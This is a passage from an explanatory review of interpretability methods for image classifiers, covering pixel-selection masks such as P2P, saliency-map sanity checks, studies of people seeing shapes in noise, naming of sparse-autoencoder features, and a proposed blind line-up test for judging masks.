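4. If the classifier's confidence is below a target, such as 99%, the method allows a larger share of the image and tries again.

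The selector and the classifier are trained together, with a random limit on the selected area for each image. The last step applies only to new images, so easy images can have smaller masks than hard ones.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt measured accuracy and, where outlines of the objects were available, the share of the selected area that lay on the object. COCO-10 and ImageNet-9 are collections of everyday photographs with ten and nine classes:

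| Dataset (average area kept) | Full image, accuracy | Pixel grid, accuracy | REAL-X, accuracy | P2P, accuracy | REAL-X, share on object | P2P, share on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (20%) | 95.8% | 94.6% | 90.4% | 94.5% | – | – |
| COCO-10 (40%) | 89.4% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 89.5% | 33.3% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet-9 (30%) | 94.5% | 93.9% | 89.3% | 94.4% | 56.1% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet (50%) | 71.2% | 70.7% | 69.1% | 68.7% | – | – |

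A random selection would put 25.5% of its area on the object in COCO-10 and 38.5% in ImageNet-9, so P2P clearly finds the objects more often than chance. Its masks are also easier to read, because a selected region looks like part of a clock or a train rather than scattered dots. On the full ImageNet, though, P2P was less accurate than the grid, and in COCO-10 more than half of the area it selected was background.

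The share of selected pixels that fall on the object doesn't measure how accurately a mask shows what the classifier uses. If a classifier recognises traffic lights by the sky, an accurate mask should mark the sky, and it would score badly.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt also tested whether P2P's classifier depends on the selected regions. They added the selected pixels to a black image, most important first, and checked how many the classifier needed to return to its original prediction. P2P needed fewer than the competing methods. One of these, COMET, only dims the pixels it rates as unimportant. With 40% of the pixels added, COMET's classifier returned to its original prediction for only about 60% of COCO-10 images, which suggests that it had still been using the dimmed pixels. P2P sets dropped regions to zero, so its classifier can't use their contents.

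But neither test rules out the possibility that the selector encodes the label in its choice of regions. P2P trains its selector and classifier together, as L2X does, and its selector receives the whole image. Choosing two regions out of 100 can convey up to 12.3 bits, more than the 10 needed to identify one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Using regions may even make it easier to pass on the label, because their borders follow edges and the mask can outline the object. The test feeds the masks to the same classifier, so the original prediction would return quickly whether the classifier relied on the contents of the regions or on their outline.

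Two checks would help to separate these explanations. One is to train a new classifier on P2P's masks alone, filled with plain white, to measure how much the outlines reveal. The other is to train a classifier on randomly selected regions, as in EVAL-X, and then test it on the regions that P2P selects. Using regions has made the selection easier to read, but no one has yet shown through such checks that it also makes the selection more accurate.

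The disagreement arises partly because the tasks differ. Carter and colleagues want an accurate account of an existing classifier, and for that purpose a preference for tidy regions could hide the problem. P2P builds a new classifier that has to work from whole regions. Carter and colleagues themselves call for methods that rely only on inputs people can interpret, and they found two partial remedies. Combining several networks and randomly dropping 20% of the pixels both led to larger sufficient subsets. For ResNet18, dropping pixels also raised accuracy on distorted images from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered it on normal images by about one percentage point.

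## How reliably do people name the right concept from the picture?

After the selected pixels are plotted, a person has to name what they show, such as "glasses" or "the gap at the top of the 4". No study seems to have shown people masks of selected raw pixels, with a known right answer, and counted how often they named it. In the closest test, Carter and colleagues showed people 5% of a photograph's pixels, but those people saw the colours and chose from ten classes.

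Most of the evidence comes from pictures other than plots of selected pixels. Psychologists have studied people who look for shapes in random noise, and machine-learning researchers have tested importance maps by randomizing the weights of the network used to produce them. Recent studies of naming concern features inside networks, which, unlike pixels, have no fixed place on the image grid.

### Seeing a letter in noise

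Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, asked observers to look for the letter S in white noise, in which every pixel is random. No image contained an S, yet the observers firmly believed that they saw one. In a second experiment, observers saw a smile on a face, although according to *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, the faces had no mouth, only added noise.

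*Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* (Schyns, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure in which experimenters tell observers that half of the images hide a target. The observers answer yes or no to each image, and the experimenters correlate every pixel with the answers. Plotting these correlations on the grid gives a "classification image", which resembled an S in the letter experiment.

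A simple model shows how the S appears. Suppose an observer expects an S that covers 100 pixels, and each pixel in an image is black or white with equal probability. The observer accepts an image whenever more than 50 of those 100 pixels are black. On average, about 54 of them are black in the accepted images and about 46 in the rejected ones, while pixels outside the S are black half of the time in both groups. Subtracting the average rejected image from the average accepted one leaves about 0.08 at each pixel of the S and about zero elsewhere. With 10,000 images, the random error at each pixel is about 0.01, so the S stands out clearly even though a typical accepted image matches it in only four more pixels than expected by chance.

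Real observers are less consistent, but the effect is strong enough to appear anyway. The magazine Discover describes an experiment in which five volunteers each judged over 10,000 random black-and-white grids and "detected" a face in 44% of them. All five were shocked to learn that none of the grids contained a face. According to cogsci.nl, a website on cognitive science, the subtraction would have left a uniform image if people had pressed the keys at random.

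People can also report different objects in the same noise. Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, tested 699 students with images made of dark blobs in three sizes. The students first practised on images containing increasingly faint faces or letters, then judged 480 images of pure noise. Those looking for faces reported one in 32% of the images, and those looking for letters reported one in 36% of the same images. Most said afterwards they were convinced some targets had been there. Some of the yes answers were probably guesses, because each image stayed up for at most 0.6 seconds and the instructions encouraged students to say yes about half the time.

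In a third experiment, Rieth and colleagues drew a head-sized oval on every image. Without the oval, dark patches scattered all over the image had prompted people to report a face. With it, the classification image showed a pattern of eyes, nose and mouth. People could tell from the oval where the parts of a face should be. A plot that lays selected pixels over a sample digit gives readers a similar frame of reference.

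Schyns and colleagues describe observers as comparing the image with memory and saying yes when it matches the expected shape even slightly by chance. Briscoe, in *Superimposed Mental Imagery*, instead suggests that observers unknowingly project a mental image onto the screen. *You Don't See What I See* links some personality traits to a greater tendency to see things that are not there, which is a reason to ask several readers about a mask.

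Someone reading a mask has more time and sees a sharper picture than these observers did, so the percentages don't apply to masks. But a caption can have the same effect as the instructions, because a reader who learns from it that the method "found the digit" knows what to look for. A paper may also print only the mask that looks most like the expected shape. If one random mask in 20 happens to resemble that shape, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 runs will produce such a mask.

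### Scrambling the network

The shape a reader sees in an importance map may really be there but come from the image rather than from anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes two tests for this. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redraws the map at each step. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. If the maps hardly differ in either test, they can't be showing what the network learned.

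Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that marks the areas a late layer responds to, both passed. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels but discards negative signals on the way, failed. Its maps still outlined the object after the researchers had scrambled the upper layers, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Weili Nie and his co-authors explained the result mathematically the same year by showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

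Adebayo and his colleagues also found that the input remained visible in maps that multiply each pixel's slope by its brightness. On MNIST, the product is zero wherever there is no ink, so even random slopes produce a speckled digit.

Leon Sixt and his co-authors extended these results in 2020. They examined eight methods that alter the signal on its way back to the pixels, and found that the maps from all but one did not depend on the later layers. PatternAttribution, which did well in the linear scenario of XAI-TRIS, was among those that failed. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld weakened the results in 2021 by arguing that the choice of task could explain some of them. If an image contains one object on an empty background, a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps of that object because there is nothing else to mark.

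Alexander Binder and his co-authors added in 2023 that a useless map can easily pass the test. A map of pure noise, for example, changes completely when the weights change. They also showed that scrambling the upper layers tends to leave strong signals in the lower layers strong, so even a good map should change only partly. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a map, and failing it is a warning that calls for a second look at the task.

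None of this measures what people conclude from the maps. Adebayo and co-authors tested that in 2020 by asking people to recognise defective classifiers. Participants mostly failed to recognise them from the maps and relied on the predicted labels instead.

The equivalent test for a selection mask is to shuffle the labels and select the pixels again. On MNIST, the selected pixels would probably still cluster in the middle of the image.

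### Names that could turn out wrong

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argue in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020) that the field relies too much on pictures that feel right. Their examples include importance maps and the belief that a unit which responds to only one class must matter to the network. In separate experiments, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 to make its units 2.5 times less selective without reducing its accuracy. They want researchers to turn interpretations into predictions that an experiment could refute.

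"These pixels lie in the informative part of the image" rules out very little, because nearly any central mask fits it. "These pixels mark the gap at the top of the 4" is better because it predicts that adding ink there will push a classifier from 4 towards 9 more than adding the same amount elsewhere in the digit. It also predicts that the classifier will make more mistakes on 4s written with a closed top. If neither happens, the name is wrong, even if it fits the picture well.

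There is still good reason to look at the picture first. Without the map by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, which highlighted the eyes, few people would have thought to test a lipstick classifier by replacing them. A heatmap also led Carter and colleagues to the tie-breaking quirk in their program. Leavitt and Morcos themselves recommend intuition as a starting point.

When a reader gets a name from a picture, the same picture can't be used as further evidence for that name. One remedy is to split the image set in two, draw the mask from the first half, write down the name and its prediction, and test the prediction on the second half. Testing more names also raises the chance that a wrong one passes. If a reader proposes five wrong names and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, at least one will pass 23% of the time.

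### Naming features inside a network

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) tested the names given to features by whether they predict something. The features are internal to two vision networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, so the results apply to selected raw pixels only by analogy. Each network divides a photograph into patches and describes each patch with 1,024 numbers. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384.

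Researchers usually name such a feature by looking at the photographs that activate it most, with the active patches highlighted. This is ambiguous when two properties occur in the same place, such as the colour and the texture of the same feathers. Gu and colleagues therefore change the feature and rebuild the image:

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Here h is the patch's list of numbers, z is how active the feature is, and w is the direction in which the feature moves the list. A γ of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. A decoder then turns the altered numbers back into a picture. For one bird feature, the top photographs suggested that the concept was pale tail feathers, but it could also have been the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Turning the feature up made the tail bright white.

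To score the names, they had the model GPT-5.6-Terra describe each feature in one sentence. The same model then read the sentence, looked at two similar photographs and chose the one that activated the feature more, so guessing would give 50%. In a second version it saw the example pictures instead of the sentence. The test used 200 DINOv3 features and 1,000 pairs of bird photographs:

| Evidence about the feature | Accuracy from the name | Accuracy from the pictures |
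|---|---|---|
| Photographs that activate it most | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| The same, plus images with it turned down and up | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Photographs that activate it most and least | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All of these | 67.1% | 72.9% |

The rebuilt images improved the names by 1.8 points when the model otherwise had only the top photographs, but did not improve them when it also had photographs with low activation. That gain is 18 pairs out of 1,000, which is close to the sampling error. Results also vary with the features tested. The top photographs alone gave 63.4% in this test and 70.6% in another test on 200 DINOv3 features from the same collection of birds.

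The benefit was clearer when the model was given the pictures themselves. In a larger test with 1,000 features for each combination of network and dataset, adding the rebuilt images to the top and bottom photographs raised accuracy in seven of eight combinations, by up to 1.8 points. Putting the evidence into a single sentence evidently loses some of it, since with all the evidence, accuracy was 5.8 points lower with the name than with the pictures.

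The rebuilt images were imperfect. When Gu and colleagues fed them back into the network, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, so some pictures of a feature "turned up" may have misled the model. The score also doesn't prove that a name is correct. If white tails usually go with a certain wing pattern, the name "white tail" will predict a feature that captures the wing pattern quite well. Matching the two photographs for overall similarity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

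People can do well on the related task of matching pictures rather than naming a concept. Judy Borowski and her co-authors reported in 2021 that participants correctly picked which of two images activated a feature more strongly 92% of the time after seeing natural examples, and 82% after seeing images that a computer had optimised to activate the feature. These figures are hard to compare with those for GPT-5.6-Terra because the task's difficulty depends on which pairs of images are chosen.

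The choice of example images can also mislead a reader about what to name a feature. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that when researchers collect every image above a cut-off, many may only just pass it, so a slightly different cut-off can change the set of images and suggest another meaning. Optimised images avoid the cut-off but may not look natural. Zhou and colleagues instead give each natural image a weight that rises smoothly with the feature's activation. A mask also has a cut-off, so it helps to check whether the name stays the same with 15 or 25 pixels instead of 20.

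### A blind test for a 20-pixel mask

In the tests on bird photographs, examples without the feature helped the names more than rebuilt images did. Null masks, which a researcher makes so that they can't contain the concept, offer a similar contrast for selected pixels. Suppose a method has picked 20 pixels to separate 3s from 8s, and its developers believe that they mark the left-hand strokes that close the loops of the 8. A test could go as follows:

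1. Shuffle the labels among the training images and run the whole selection again. Repeat this 19 times, adjusting the settings so that each mask has 20 pixels.
2. Make another 19 masks by drawing 20 random positions from the central 400, with pixels that are bright in the variance map more likely to come up.
3. Plot every mask in the same colours, without a caption, a sample digit or any brightness values.
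4. Show one group of readers the real mask among the 19 from shuffled labels, and another group the real mask among the 19 random ones, always in a new order.
5. Ask each reader to write down a name, or "nothing", for all 20 pictures, and only then to pick the one that came from the correct labels.

The readers may know that the task was to separate 3s from 8s. They will then look for parts of those digits in all 20 pictures, so their expectation doesn't favour the real one. The person who hands out the pictures shouldn't know which one is real either.

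Andreas Buja and his co-authors proposed such line-ups for statistical plots in 2009. If the real mask looks no different from the others, a reader picks it with a probability of 1 in 20. The table gives the smallest number of correct picks that luck would produce at most 5% of the time. Its last column shows how often the test would succeed if readers could really find the mask 30% of the time:

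| Readers | Correct picks needed | Probability by luck | Probability if readers find it 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0% | 30% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.2% | 62% |
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 89% |
| 40 | 5 | 4.8% | over 99% |

Twenty readers is therefore a reasonable number. Asking one vision-language model 20 times is not a substitute, because it will tend to repeat the same mistake.

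The probabilities assume that the readers' answers are independent. If everyone sees the same real mask, one accidental resemblance could sway them all. It is safer to give each reader a real mask from a different random half of the images, with null masks made from the same half. With 20 readers and null masks made by shuffling labels, this requires 400 selection runs, which is easy with the lasso but takes a lot of compute with a neural network.

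Mixing the two kinds of null mask in one line-up would also make the calculation wrong. If a line-up held ten masks from shuffled labels and nine random ones, and readers could rule out the random ones because they were clumpier, they would be guessing among only 11 pictures. The probability that three or more of ten readers succeed by luck would then rise from 1.2% to 5.5%.

Separate line-ups also help explain a failure. If readers can tell the real mask from random pixels but not from masks selected using shuffled labels, the visible pattern probably comes from a general tendency of the method, such as spreading its pixels out, rather than from the difference between 3 and 8. Shuffling labels changes nothing for a method that ignores them, such as the concrete autoencoder. The experimenter can instead shuffle each pixel's values across the images independently, which leaves the variance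 map unchanged.

Correctly picking the real mask from among null masks shows that it looks different, but the names readers give each mask have to be counted separately. If 12 of 20 readers write "left side of an 8" under the real mask and 11 of 20 write it under a typical null mask, the name gives almost no information about the selection.

The experimenter can check names against a known answer by making one mask for each of four tasks, such as 3 against 8, 4 against 9, 1 against 7 and 5 against 6, and asking readers to match the masks to the tasks. A reader who guesses has a 1 in 24 chance of getting all four right, and two readers who guess independently have a 1 in 576 chance of both doing so.
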